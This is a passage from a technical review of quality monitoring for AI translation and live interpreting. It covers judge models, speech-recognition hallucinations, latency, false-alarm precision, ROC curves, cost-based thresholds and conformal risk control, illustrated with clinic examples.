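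The human labels also have a weakness, since they come from one person. Metzger accepted as valid about a third of the translations that the panel had called faulty, mostly ones with supposed minor errors.

A live monitor also needs a fixed threshold, because it cannot rank a day's sentences before deciding which to check. For example, it could raise an alarm when any of the three judges gives a score of 60 or less. Measured against the panel's labels, this rule caught 53% of the major errors and flagged about five of the 2,456 valid translations, a false alarm rate of 0.2%. Measured against the human labels, it caught 76% and flagged about 11 of 310 valid translations, or 3.5%. The human-labelled set contained many deliberately difficult cases, so neither pair of figures predicts how the rule would perform on ordinary text.

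### Why stronger judges did better

Metzger repeated the scoring with weaker judges, namely Kimi K2.6 and the three translating models, none of which scored its own work. Against the panel's labels, the AUC fell from 97 to 89, and the share of major errors caught in the riskiest 10% fell from 82% to 61%. The stronger judges had an unfair advantage in this comparison because they had also supplied the labels. But they still did better against the human labels, with an AUC of 92 compared with 79 for the weaker judges.

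This is probably because a judge has to understand the source to notice that a translation is wrong. A model that cannot tell who is capturing whom in a Pali sentence has little basis for rejecting a translation that reverses the roles.

Metzger concludes that the signal depends on the judge being stronger than the translator. The experiment supports only the simpler claim that stronger judges do better. It did not test the strong judges on translations by equally strong models, so it can't show how much their advantage over the translator mattered. A clinic that already translates with the best available model will have to use a judge that is no stronger than its translator.

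### Why the other signals added nothing

In the whole collection, the 20% of translations with the most novel sources contained an estimated 49% of the major errors. Selecting the same share by disagreement caught 41%, and selecting it by embedding distance caught 37%. The best mixture, 70% novelty and 30% disagreement, caught 61%, but only 9% of the translations it selected had a major error. On the 3,000 labelled translations, back-translation had an AUC of 82, the same as this mixture.

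Combining these signals with the judge scores made the ranking worse. Adding novelty and disagreement lowered the AUC from 97 to 94, and adding back-translation as well lowered it to 92. Novelty indicates only that a passage is difficult and gives all three of its translations the same risk, so adding it to the judge scores moves good translations of difficult passages up the list. At 20%, novelty also found only two major errors that the judges had missed.

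The weaker signals could still help decide when to use a more expensive judge. A monitor can measure a sentence's novelty before translation begins, so it could send unusual sentences to a stronger model. Metzger proposed this kind of sequence but did not test it as a whole.

### When the judge shares the translator's gaps

Two detectors provide much less protection if they miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 20% of the clinic's 20 faulty segments. If their misses are independent, both will miss about 4% of the segments, or fewer than one on average. If they always miss the same ones, four faulty segments will get through, and the second detector adds nothing.

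In the Pali results, the stronger and weaker judges missed many of the same errors. At the 10% level, the stronger judges missed 38 of the 207 major errors and the weaker judges missed 80. If these misses had been independent, both groups would have missed about 15 of the same errors, but they both missed 33. Some errors may simply be hard for any judge, and the panel may have mislabelled others. Either way, a clinic can't multiply two published miss rates to work out how well the detectors will perform together.

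Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere trained a translation model by rewarding output that a judge model scored highly. The translation model's average quality stayed about the same, but it got worse in a few languages with little training data because the judge was weak in them. Further training on those languages fixed the problem. A clinic that monitored the translation model with the same judge would probably have accepted many of the worse translations.

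Judge models may also favour translations that follow the source's structure closely. In Kim and colleagues' rankings, machine translations corrected by people ranked 1.3 on average, while translations people wrote from scratch ranked 13.3. The corrected versions may have been better, but if the judge was penalising freer wording, it could raise false alarms over good translations and miss bad literal ones, such as the question in the Kansas traffic stop.

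Using models from different companies helps somewhat. In Popov and colleagues' test, merging the reports of three different models found 82% of the severe errors, compared with 79% for three runs of one model. But judges that receive only text depend on the same transcript, so none can catch a speech recognition error such as "fifteen" transcribed as "fifty".

### Cost and delay

Popov and colleagues estimated what it costs to mark the errors in 10,000 segments. A single request per segment cost $20 with Gemini 3 Flash, $85 with GPT-5.4 and $385 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The merged judges cost $1,720, and one professional expert cost $48,920. The expert took about 21 minutes per segment because the task was a detailed annotation rather than a quick safety check. Even the merged judges cost only about 17 cents a segment, so for many clinics delay will be a bigger problem than price.

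| Method | Extra work for each segment | Effect on delay |
|---|---|---|
| Trained QE model | One pass through a fairly small network | Usually the shortest |
| Judge that returns a score | One request with a very short answer | Short if the model doesn't reason first |
| Judge that lists errors | One request with a longer answer | Grows with the length of the list |
| Several judges, merged | Several requests, then one to combine them | At least two answers in a row |
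| Back-translation | A second translation and a comparison | Starts only when the first translation is ready |
| Disagreement | Two or more other translations and a comparison | Small if all the systems start together |

Reasoning can improve a model's answer, but Kocmi and colleagues consider it too slow for production translation and trained their model to work without it. Garland and Berger reduced costs by sending up to 20 segments in one request, but a live AI interpreter can't hold back the first sentence of a conversation while it collects more.

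A clinic could instead have the judge model give each segment only a score, and request a list of errors when the score falls below the threshold. Most segments would then be delayed only by the time it takes to generate a few tokens, and the interpreter on call would still see which words the judge marked as wrong.

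## Monitoring live speech

The checks described so far compare a translation with a written source. In live speech, a speech recogniser produces that source, which may already contain errors. Software also has to estimate where each sentence ends, and the listener may hear part of a translation before the monitor can score it.

### Errors that enter before translation

In *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, Ding (2026) played English recordings to five commercial AI interpreters and examined their Chinese output. In one recording, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic mentioned "engineering leads" who no longer write code. One system transcribed this as "engineering leaks", and its Chinese output described a leak of engineering information and included a question about who was responsible. As with "fifty" for "fifteen", comparing the transcript with the translation would not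 expose the mistake.

All five systems displayed their transcripts, so Ding and a second rater could check which major errors followed a recognition error. In a passage from a prepared speech, 63% to 88% of major errors did, depending on the system. In a passage from the interview, the share was 94% for one of the two weakest systems but only 18% (2 of 11) for the strongest.

In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026), Züfle, Liu and colleagues measured how much recognition errors harm the QE model COMET Kiwi. They transcribed conference talks with the speech recogniser Whisper, which had a word error rate of 24%, and gave the model either these transcripts or human ones. They scored the model with Kendall's tau, which compares pairs of translations of the same sentence. Tau is the share of pairs the model ranks in the same order as people do, minus the share it ranks in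 the opposite order.

When Whisper's transcripts replaced human ones, tau fell from 0.33 to 0.28 for English–German and from 0.36 to 0.29 for English–Chinese. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.28 means the model ranks 64% of pairs correctly, compared with 66% for a tau of 0.33. Recognition errors therefore made the rankings somewhat less accurate, but the model was not much better than guessing even with human transcripts.

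A monitor can take the audio as input instead of a transcript. In *HydraQE*, Krahn and Fosler-Lussier (2026) built such a QE model from a speech recogniser. In the official test of a 2026 competition, its best version had a tau of 0.298, slightly above COMET Kiwi's 0.285. COMET Kiwi had human transcripts in this test, which a live monitor never has, so audio's advantage may be larger in practice.

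A model with access to the audio may not use all of it. "You stopped taking it" can be a question or a statement, depending on intonation. Züfle and colleagues tested QE models on pairs of translations where only the sound of the speech showed which was right. Some pairs depended on intonation or stress. Others depended on the speaker's gender, which affects word endings in French, Spanish and Italian. Two existing audio models, SpeechQE and BLASER, did no better than guessing. The researchers' own models were also unreliable, partly because they tended to score the translation without using the audio.

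### Guessed sentence boundaries

Speech has no full stops, so a live system usually has to divide the audio itself. Many systems cut at silences, but speakers pause mid-sentence and run separate sentences together. Cutting the audio into pieces of equal length often works better, although it ignores meaning. In *How "Real" is Your Real-Time Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation System?*, Papi, Polák and colleagues (2024) reviewed 110 papers and found that most researchers had tested systems on speech that people had already divided into sentences.

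Suppose a doctor says "Take two of these tablets", pauses to find the box, and adds "only if the pain comes back". If the software cuts at the pause, the patient first hears an unconditional instruction. The monitor would rate that segment highly because it correctly translates the words before the pause. Züfle and colleagues point out that standard QE models assume correctly divided input. COMET Partial, a version trained on badly divided text, had a tau of only 0.12 on their data.

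The opposite mistake is to merge two speakers' words. In Ding's interview, the guest said "thank you for having me" and the host replied "Not at all". The system with the best overall results for meaning treated the two remarks as one sentence, and its Chinese output thanked someone for not having the speaker attend in person. None of the five systems separated the speakers in its output. The same fault could occur in a police interview with two officers, and a monitor would need to know who was speaking to catch it.

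### Text invented during silence

Speech recognisers sometimes transcribe words that nobody said. Whisper, for example, uses a language model to write the transcript, and this model may continue with likely text when the audio has little or no speech. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran Whisper large-v3 on clips without speech. The model wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of faint background noise (62%), 97% of 600 music clips and 90% of 1,168 clips of other sounds without voices.

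Published rates vary with the audio and with what counts as output. Whisper large-v3 produced at least a full stop for every one of Zolkepli's clips, whereas *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test in which the model produced text for 40% of non-speech recordings. Newer recognisers do better but still produce text from noise. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so for 25% of noise-only files, compared with 4.5% for a model trained to recognise when the audio was too uncertain to transcribe.

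A conversation is mostly speech, so these rates overstate how often a user would encounter the fault. Zolkepli also searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for long repetitions and for words where a voice detector had found no speech. Such output appeared in 2.9% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones, 0.4% from conference calls and 0.05% from parliamentary speeches. Audio from a phone on a clinic desk is probably most like the meeting recordings. The rate for meetings is almost ninety times the 1 in 3,000 estimated earlier for hallucinations in text translation, although it is measured per clip rather than per sentence.

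Some patients face a higher risk of invented text. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips of speech from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they described violence. Whisper invented more text for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

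To catch invented speech, the monitor could run a voice detector and raise an alarm when the transcript contains words but the audio contains no voice. This could miss some cases because the detector may mistake noise for speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cites a test in which Silero, a common voice detector, correctly identified only 61% of noise clips as containing no speech.

Another option is to block phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching". Zolkepli collected 40,891 of these in 100 languages. But people also say some of these phrases, so a blocklist would delete real speech. Training a recogniser to output nothing during silence can also make it miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper wrote words for 17% of the silent clips, but it correctly transcribed only 41% of the spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the original. Zolkepli got better results by training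 on both silence and recordings of the suspect phrases. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and correctly transcribed 83% of the spoken phrases.

The type of invented text is changing too. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that when researchers masked 30% of the audio, a small Whisper model inserted 51,797 words into its transcripts, and 86% of the insertions were repetition loops. Qwen3-ASR inserted only 1,353 words, and 3% of its insertions were loops. Most of the rest completed a sentence or substituted different content. A check for repeated phrases would catch most of Whisper's insertions but almost none of Qwen's.

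### Marking errors in speech translation

Macháček, Züfle and Klejch (2026), in *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors*, tested whether existing tools could mark incorrect words in speech translations. Three volunteers first marked the errors in 329 segments from 32 minutes of audio in four language directions. They judged each error by its effect on a listener. For example, a mistranslated name was minor if a knowledgeable listener could work out the right one.

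The researchers then ran two tools, xCOMET and Qwen2.5-Omni, on the same segments. xCOMET received the recognised transcript and the translation. Qwen2.5-Omni is a 7-billion-parameter model that can take audio as well as text. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for the overlap between each tool's marks and the volunteers'. Two volunteers marked their segments again a month later, which shows how consistent one person's marks are.

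| Direction | xCOMET with transcript | Qwen with transcript and audio | Same person a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 22.3 | 18.1 | Not tested |
| English to Czech | 38.7 | 29.9 | 71.9 |
| English to German | 30.5 | 30.1 | 55.5 |
| English to Hebrew | 1.8 | 17.5 | Not tested |

For Czech and German, the better tool scored a little over half as high as the person's second attempt. In Hebrew, xCOMET marked almost nothing, possibly because its training data contained little Hebrew. In the other three directions, replacing the speech recogniser's transcripts with human ones changed xCOMET's scores by two points or less, so recognition errors did not cause most of its mistakes there.

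About half the errors began in speech recognition and half in translation. xCOMET was better at finding translation errors, with an average F1 of 12.2 to Qwen's 11.2, while Qwen was better at finding recognition errors, with 16.0 to xCOMET's 15.1. Macháček and colleagues conclude that the tools complement each other and that a monitor needs access to the audio.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The differences are only about one point, and Qwen scored 15.2 on recognition errors with the transcript but no audio. The audio made a somewhat larger difference when the score also counted severity, raising Qwen's result on recognition errors from 11.8 to 13.0.

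The dataset is also tiny. It comes from two recordings, a debate and a research talk, with one annotator for each direction. The English–Czech and English–German results are based on 37 segments each. The tools received audio already divided into sentences, which a live monitor would not have.

Both tools are well behind the best models of late 2026, and Qwen2.5-Omni can also report speech in silent audio. When *MECAT* (2025) tested it on two silent clips, it reported someone saying "I'm going to go ahead and do that" in one and "you" in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported no speech in either. A monitor that makes this error could raise false alarms, or accept a transcript that contains the same kind of invented speech.

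### How much the listener hears before the alarm

In turn-by-turn interpreting, the speaker stops and waits for the translation, so the software can hold a segment until the monitor has scored it. In simultaneous interpreting, which is becoming common in consumer products, the translation begins while the speaker is still talking. PPC Land (2026) reports that in June Google released Gemini 3.5 Live Translate through its Translate app, offering near real-time speech translation in more than 70 languages.

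*Real-time speech-to-speech translation* (Misiunas and Ablavatski, 2025) reports that at Google, a chain of separate systems has a delay of 4 to 5 seconds, which forces people to take turns, while a direct model starts speaking 2 seconds behind the speaker, plus computing time. The kidney sentence, "Hold the kidney medicine until you speak with your kidney doctor", takes about 4 seconds to say at the speed of Ding's interview.

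The timeline below uses a delay of 4.5 seconds for the chain, counted from the end of the doctor's sentence, and 2 seconds for the direct model. It leaves out the direct model's computing time and assumes the Spanish also takes 4 seconds to say. It uses an invented figure of 1 second for the monitor to score the whole sentence.

| Seconds after the doctor starts | Turn by turn, with a chain | Simultaneous, with a direct model |
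|---|---|---|
| 2 | The doctor is still speaking | The patient starts to hear "Mantenga" (keep) |
| 4 | The doctor finishes | The patient has heard "keep the kidney medicine" |
| 6 | The chain is still working | The patient has heard the whole sentence |
| 7 | The chain is still working | The monitor raises an alarm |
| 8.5 | The translation is ready and scoring begins | – |
| 9.5 | The monitor raises an alarm, and the patient has heard nothing | – |

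The turn-by-turn alarm comes later but prevents the error from reaching the patient. If the translation is sound, the monitor adds only 1 second to the wait. The chain's own delay is less certain, though Google's *How AI made Meet’s language translation possible* says earlier chains often took 10 to 20 seconds.

The simultaneous system could also hold each sentence until the monitor has scored it. The delay before the first translated word would then be:

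$$d = T + L + s$$

Here $T$ is the length of the sentence, $L$ is how far the interpreter lags behind the speaker, and $s$ is the scoring time. For the kidney sentence, the delay would be 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 seconds, and for a 10-second sentence it would be 13. Sperber and colleagues cite average lags of 2 to 5 seconds for human simultaneous interpreters, so holding every sentence would remove much of the benefit of the faster design. *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation* (2025) describes a QE model that stops computing once it is confident in its score. This could shorten $s$, but $s$ is only one of the seven seconds.

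A monitor could score a sentence before it is complete. By the time the patient hears "Mantenga", the doctor has already said "Hold the kidney medicine until", so a fast enough monitor might catch this error. With other languages, the necessary information may come too late. The German sentence "Nehmen Sie diese Tabletten heute Abend nicht" (do not take these tablets tonight) ends with the word for "not". An interpreter that has already said "Take these tablets" has correctly translated everything said so far, so there is no error yet for the monitor to detect.

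Waiting longer gives both the interpreter and the monitor more context, and Misiunas and Ablavatski report that it improves the translation. Some captioning systems also revise text already on the screen as more speech arrives. A monitor could trigger such a revision, although the reader may already have acted on the first version. If the translation is spoken, the software can only follow it with a correction.

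### Machine and human interpreters compared

Claims that AI interpreters match people go back several years. Sperber and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. In one, machines scored higher than human interpreters on common automatic metrics, and the other reported parity. Ding notes that the second study took its human baseline from earlier literature and did not have interpreters work on the same speeches.

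Ding's own comparison, from November 2026, tested 14 professional interpreters, 12 advanced students and the five AI interpreters. They all simultaneously interpreted the same English recordings into Chinese. One recording was a prepared speech by the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, and the other was the unscripted interview. Two experienced interpreters counted the errors in two passages from each and treated five minor errors as one major error.

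On the prepared speech, the best system made the equivalent of 7 major errors in each passage. It beat 22 of the 26 people in the first passage and 21 in the second. On the interview, the best system in each passage made the equivalent of 14.4 major errors, and beat only 3 people in the first passage and 10 in the second.

People and machines also made different kinds of errors. In the first interview passage, the AI interpreters averaged 12.8 major distortions of meaning and 0.8 major omissions, compared with 4.0 and 3.1 for the human interpreters. Under pressure, the stronger interpreters left out minor details and kept the main message. Ding argues that distortions may be more dangerous than omissions because they give the listener wrong information without warning, rather than just less information. The study did not test this on listeners.

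Some of the machines' distortions would be obvious to a person following the conversation. When the interviewee said that the "march" of progress had been constant, four of the five systems translated the word as the month of March, a mistake no human interpreter made. The transcript was correct, so a text monitor could catch this error if it used the earlier sentences as context.

The study used only one recording of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of preparation from that of the speaker or the pace. Both speakers had standard accents, which favours the machines, and Ding was one of the two raters. The human interpreters had a live transcript in half of their performances, though the contrast between the speech and the interview remained when those performances were excluded. The systems date from February 2026, so current versions may do better.

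A live test in Warsaw in June 2025 gave a similar result for another language pair, Polish and English. *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair* (Korybski, Figiel and colleagues, 2026) describes how two AI interpreters worked alongside accredited interpreters and students during a lecture and question session. According to Ding's summary, the accredited interpreters did best, followed by the students and then the AI interpreters. When a speaker corrected himself mid-sentence, the accredited interpreters tidied up the sentence, but the AI interpreters produced incoherent or much shorter output.

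### What automatic scores leave out

Downie and Moorkens (2026) argue in *What do the metrics mean?* that automatic metrics alone are not a valid measure of interpreting quality. The metrics measure how closely the output matches the source or an earlier translation, not whether the interpreting achieved its purpose. The paper describes two studies of church interpreting in which the interpreters added linking words. One researcher thought these helped the congregation follow, while the other counted them as errors.

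Omissions raise the same difficulty. Interpreters who speak after the speaker has finished aim for about 75% of the original length, according to Sperber and colleagues. Ding cites a 2024 study in which MetricX, a leading translation metric, gave lower scores to output that summarised more. If developers teach AI interpreters to condense speech as professionals do, a monitor based on such a metric will raise more false alarms. In *EviSI* (2026), professional interpreters instead judged six commercial systems by criteria that allowed faithful condensation, and a language model was prompted to find the errors.

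Scores based on text also miss much of what a speaker is trying to do, such as reassure someone or express doubt. *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Ward, de Korte and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on conveying this kind of intent, in which the best system scored 1.2 points below human performance on a 5-point scale.

Downie and Moorkens still consider automatic metrics useful as a first impression alongside other assessments. Their criticism applies less to a monitor that only checks for dangerous errors, because interpreting 5 mg as 50 mg is wrong in any setting. The criticism applies fully to misunderstandings like the one in the Kansas traffic stop.

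## Setting the threshold and living with false alarms

Every detector described so far produces a score, and someone must set the threshold at which a bad score triggers the alarm. A stricter threshold catches more faults but also stops more good translations. The number of false alarms for each real fault depends heavily on how rare faults are.

### Precision when faults are rare

Suppose hallucinations occur in 1 of every 3,000 segments, the rough estimate given earlier for four commercial language models. An AI interpreter that handles 3 million segments then produces 1,000 hallucinations. A detector that catches 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 1% finds 900, but it also stops 29,990 segments without hallucinations. Its precision is 2.9%, so the person checking has to go through about 33 false alarms for each real one.

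Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises precision to 23%. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to 0.03%, or three false alarms per 10,000 correctly interpreted segments.

Ordinary errors are far more common. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (Garland and Berger, 2026) used 1,177 Chinese–English segments from WMT's 2023 campaign. Human annotators had found at least one error, however small, in 799 of them (68%), so a monitor that raised alarms at random on those segments would have a precision of 68%.

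The table shows the precision of a detector that catches 90% of faults:

| Share of segments with a fault | False alarm rate 10% | False alarm rate 1% | False alarm rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (any error, 2023 test set) | 95% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 2% (harmful errors in the clinic example) | 16% | 65% | 95% |
| 1 in 3,000 (hallucinations) | 0.3% | 2.9% | 23% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 95% precision for a monitor that would overwhelm a clinic with false alarms. Before comparing two products, a buyer needs to know which faults each vendor counted and how common they were in the test.

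### Reading an ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a detector performs at every possible threshold. The vertical axis is the share of faulty segments that the detector flags, and the horizontal axis is its false alarm rate. Random guessing follows the diagonal, while a perfect detector reaches the top left corner, where it flags every fault and nothing else. The AUC figures in earlier sections are the area under this curve.

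Neither axis depends on the base rate, so the curve stays the same if faults become rarer, even though precision falls. Garland and Berger caution that this holds only if the kinds of error also stay the same.

To draw the curve, a clinic needs a sample of segments, each with a detector score and a human verdict. Garland and Berger illustrate this with ten segments, six of which contain an error. The detector scores each from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

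| Check every segment that scores | Segments checked | Errors caught | Errors left | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or less | 1 | 1 | 5 | 83% | 0% |
| 75 or less | 2 | 1 | 5 | 83% | 25% |
| 93 or less | 3 | 2 | 4 | 67% | 25% |
| 95 or less | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 99 or less | 8 | 5 | 1 | 17% | 75% |
| 100 or less | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

A clinic with a fixed review budget chooses its threshold based on how many segments its staff can check. If they can check 30% of segments, the clinic sets the threshold at 93, and four of the six errors remain, or 40 errors per 100 segments translated. Metzger's tests on Pali scripture also used fixed review budgets.

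A clinic with a fixed error target starts from that target and works back to the threshold. If it accepts at most 10 faulty segments per 100, only one error can remain among the ten segments, so it has to set the threshold at 99 and have staff check 80% of the segments.

Both calculations assume the checker corrects every error they see. If the checker catches only 80% of them, reviewing eight segments leaves two errors on average: the one the detector missed and one of the five it flagged.

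Three segments share a score of 95, so the clinic can check three segments or six, but it can't use the scores to choose four or five. Judge models that give round numbers often create such ties. The detector's AUC is 48, slightly worse than guessing. The table is only a teaching example, but it shows that a clinic can meet an error target even with a detector this bad if it checks nearly everything.

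When faults are rare, only the far left of the curve matters, because a false alarm rate above 1% gives the checkers more alarms than they can handle. The AUC covers the whole curve, so it can hide differences between detectors in that region. Garland and Berger give an example where two detectors' curves cross. COMET Kiwi was better at finding errors among the worst-scoring segments, which is what a live monitor needs to do, while an older tool, prismSrc, was better at picking out error-free segments.

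Published test sets are usually too small to measure very low false alarm rates. The Chinese–English set has 378 error-free segments, so a single false alarm changes the rate by 0.26 percentage points. The set could not reliably distinguish a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% from one with 0.3%, although the second would raise three times as many.

Garland and Berger suggest using at least roughly 50 faulty and 50 error-free segments to get a usable curve. If 2% of segments are faulty, a clinic would need to label about 2,500 random segments to find 50 faulty ones. If hallucinations occur in 1 in 3,000 segments, it would need to label about 150,000 to find 50 hallucinations.

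### Better translation is harder to monitor

For each of two language pairs, Garland and Berger chose the translation systems WMT listed first, in the middle and last in 2023. They then measured how well detectors separated each system's faulty segments from its error-free ones.

| Translation system | Place in WMT's 2023 list | AUC of the other detector | AUC of COMET Kiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English: Lan-BridgeMT | First | 72 (MetricX) | 66 |
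| Chinese–English: ONLINE-A | Middle | 81 (MetricX) | 78 |
| Chinese–English: ANVITA | Last | 81 (MetricX) | 79 |
| English–German: GPT-4 | First | 69 (GEMBA) | 72 |
| English–German: Lan-BridgeMT | Middle | 80 (GEMBA) | 75 |
| English–German: AIRC | Last | 83 (GEMBA) | 81 |

In all four comparisons, AUC was lowest for the best translation system. Garland and Berger explain this by saying that better systems make subtler errors. The results were similar when they ignored minor errors, so the effect isn't just due to small slips in good translations. But they tested only three systems for each language pair, all from 2023, and the differences between the middle and last systems were mostly within the margin of error.

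If the pattern holds for current models, upgrading the interpreter will make the monitor look worse. Over 10,000 segments, the clinic's original monitor catches 160 errors, misses 40 and raises 980 false alarms. Suppose a better interpreter makes only 50 errors, but they are subtler, so the monitor misses 30% of them instead of 20%. It now catches 35, misses 15 and raises 995 false alarms, and its precision falls from 14% to 3%. Patients are safer because fewer errors get past the monitor, but the checkers review almost as many alarms and find a real error far less often.

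The clinic should also draw a new curve after an upgrade. Garland and Berger advise using a sample from the same translation system, language pair, subject and type of text as the segments the monitor will score.

### When a check is worth its cost

One way to choose a budget or an error target is to compare the cost of a check with the harm it prevents. Let $p$ be the probability that a segment contains an error, $r$ the probability that the checker catches it, $L$ the harm if the error reaches the listener, and $c$ the cost of the check, including the delay.

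If the software releases the segment unchecked, the expected harm is $pL$. With a check, the clinic pays $c$, and some expected harm remains because the checker may miss the error. Checking is the better choice when

$$c + p(1-r)L < pL$$

which simplifies to

$$p \times r \times L > c \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{rL}$$

Suppose a check costs $2, the checker catches 80% of errors, and an error that gets through does $500 of harm on average. The clinic should then check any segment with more than a 0.5% chance of an error, because 2 / (0.8 × 500) = 0.005. The figures are invented, and changing them moves the limit a long way:

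| Situation | Cost of a check | Share of errors the checker catches | Harm of an error | Check when the chance of an error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard case | $2 | 80% | $500 | 0.5% |
| Dose of a dangerous drug | $2 | 80% | $5,000 | 0.05% |
| Small talk | $2 | 80% | $20 | 12.5% |
| Emergency, where waiting is costly | $20 | 80% | $500 | 5% |
| Tired checker | $2 | 20% | $500 | 2% |

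A single threshold doesn't suit a whole conversation. The monitor should call in a human at a far lower level of suspicion for a sentence containing a dose than for a remark about the weather. A simple rule that looks for numbers and drug names could set the threshold for each sentence.

The rule also shows that a monitor with low precision can still be useful. Only 2.9% of alarms in the first example were real, but in the standard case, checking an alarm would still prevent about $12 of harm on average and cost $2. That average can include many alarms that are not worth checking, so the clinic should apply the rule to the segments closest to the threshold.

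If alarms arrive faster than the interpreters on call can handle them, patients wait longer and $c$, the cost of a check, goes up. If false alarms make the checkers less attentive, $r$ goes down. Both changes raise the limit, so the clinic should check fewer segments.

### Turning a score into a probability

To use the cost rule, the clinic needs to know $p$, the probability that a segment contains an error, which most detectors don't provide. The kidney sentence's score of 0.64 doesn't mean it had a 36% chance of being wrong. The clinic can estimate $p$ from labelled segments. If 3 of 100 past segments with scores near 0.64 contained an error, $p$ is about 3% for a segment with that score.

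When faults are rare, few labelled segments will contain one, and odds are easier to work with. At a rate of 1 in 3,000, there are 2,999 fault-free segments for each hallucination. The 0.5% limit corresponds to 199 fault-free segments for each hallucination. A score therefore justifies a check only if it is at least 15 times as common among hallucinations as among fault-free segments, since 2,999 / 199 is about 15.

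At a base rate of 2%, there are only 49 fault-free segments for each faulty one, so an average segment is already risky enough to need a human check. The monitor is then used to find segments safe enough to skip, which are those with scores at least four times as common among fault-free segments as among faulty ones. If it finds few of these, the clinic would be better off booking a human interpreter for the whole conversation.

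Garland and Berger find the best threshold at the point where a line of a given slope touches the upper left edge of the ROC curve. The slope is the number of correct segments per faulty one, divided by the number of false alarms that do as much damage as one miss. In their example, there are five correct segments for each faulty one and a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, so the slope is 5/10, or 1/2. At the best threshold, accepting one more percentage point of false alarms catches half a percentage point more of the errors.

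If hallucinations occurred at a rate of 1 in 3,000 and a miss were still only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the slope would be about 300. Raising the false alarm rate by 0.1 points would then be worthwhile only if it caught another 30% of the hallucinations. Few detectors could do that, so someone who weighs misses this way should hardly monitor for hallucinations. With the costs in the standard case, the slope is 15, the same as the ratio above.

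### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that worked well on a labelled sample may have done so by luck. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a way to choose one with a mathematical guarantee, whatever the detector and however its scores are distributed. Applied to a translation monitor, the method has three steps:

1. Bilingual staff label $n$ randomly chosen past segments as faulty or sound, including segments that raised no alarm.
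2. For each possible threshold, the clinic counts how many of the faulty segments it would have released. Call this number $k$.
3. The clinic picks the threshold with the fewest alarms for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the risk the clinic is willing to accept. The next segment is guaranteed to have a probability of at most $\alpha$ of being both faulty and released.

The "+1" in the numerator treats the next segment as a miss, which is the worst case. The rest of the argument depends on exchangeability, which means that if someone shuffled the next segment in with the $n$ labelled ones, nothing about them would show which was new. The new segment is then no more likely to be a miss than any of the others. The threshold keeps the share of misses among all $n + 1$ segments at or below $\alpha$, so the new segment's chance of being a miss is also at most $\alpha$.

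With 999 labelled segments and a limit of 1%, the threshold may release at most nine faulty ones. With a limit of 0.1%, it must release none. For a limit of 1 in 3,000, the clinic would need at least 2,999 labelled segments and a threshold that catches every fault among them. With fewer labels, the clinic could keep the guarantee only by checking every segment.

Ties can make this worse. In Garland and Berger's ten segments, a faulty segment and a sound one both had a perfect score of 100. Any threshold that releases the sound segment also releases the faulty one, so the lowest risk that this sample can guarantee without checking every segment is 2/11, or 18%.

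The guarantee does not limit false alarms, so even a useless detector can meet it, but a worse detector leaves more segments for a human to check. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the best and worst cases. For the clinic's interpreter, with 2% of segments faulty and a limit of 1%, a perfect detector would release 99% of segments, while a random number generator could release half. At a limit of 0.1%, the perfect detector would still release 98%, but the random one only 5%.

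Wang and colleagues used the method to accept or reject translations from English into formal logic, which robots can follow as instructions. They scored each translation by combining back-translation with disagreement between repeated runs. *CARE* (2026) applies the method to summaries of medical texts, where it limits the chance that a summary contains an unflagged invented sentence. Neither involves translation between human languages, though the mathematics would be the same.

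The guarantee also holds only on average. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, using it to set how much of each image a model should mark to miss at most 10% of the growth's area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. A clinic has only one labelled sample, and a threshold set from it could miss more than the target.

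### Why a new topic or language breaks the guarantee

If a clinic labels segments from routine check-ups and then opens a cancer ward, new segments will contain drug names and diagnoses that were rare in the sample, so they will no longer be exchangeable with the labelled ones. Exchangeability also fails if the clinic adds Vietnamese to a monitor it calibrated on Spanish, or if the vendor updates the translation model without notice.

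Angelopoulos and colleagues worked out how much the guarantee can weaken. They measure the change by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. It runs from 0 for identical conditions to 1 for conditions with nothing in common. The limit on the risk becomes $\alpha$ plus the sum of these distances over all the labelled segments. With 999 labelled segments, a distance of just 0.001 for each adds 0.999 to the limit, so the risk is only guaranteed to be below about 100%.

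This is a worst case, and the real risk may hardly change, but the clinic couldn't tell from the formula. Giovannotti (2023) confirmed in tests on quality estimation that a related method needs exchangeable data to perform at its best (*Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions*).

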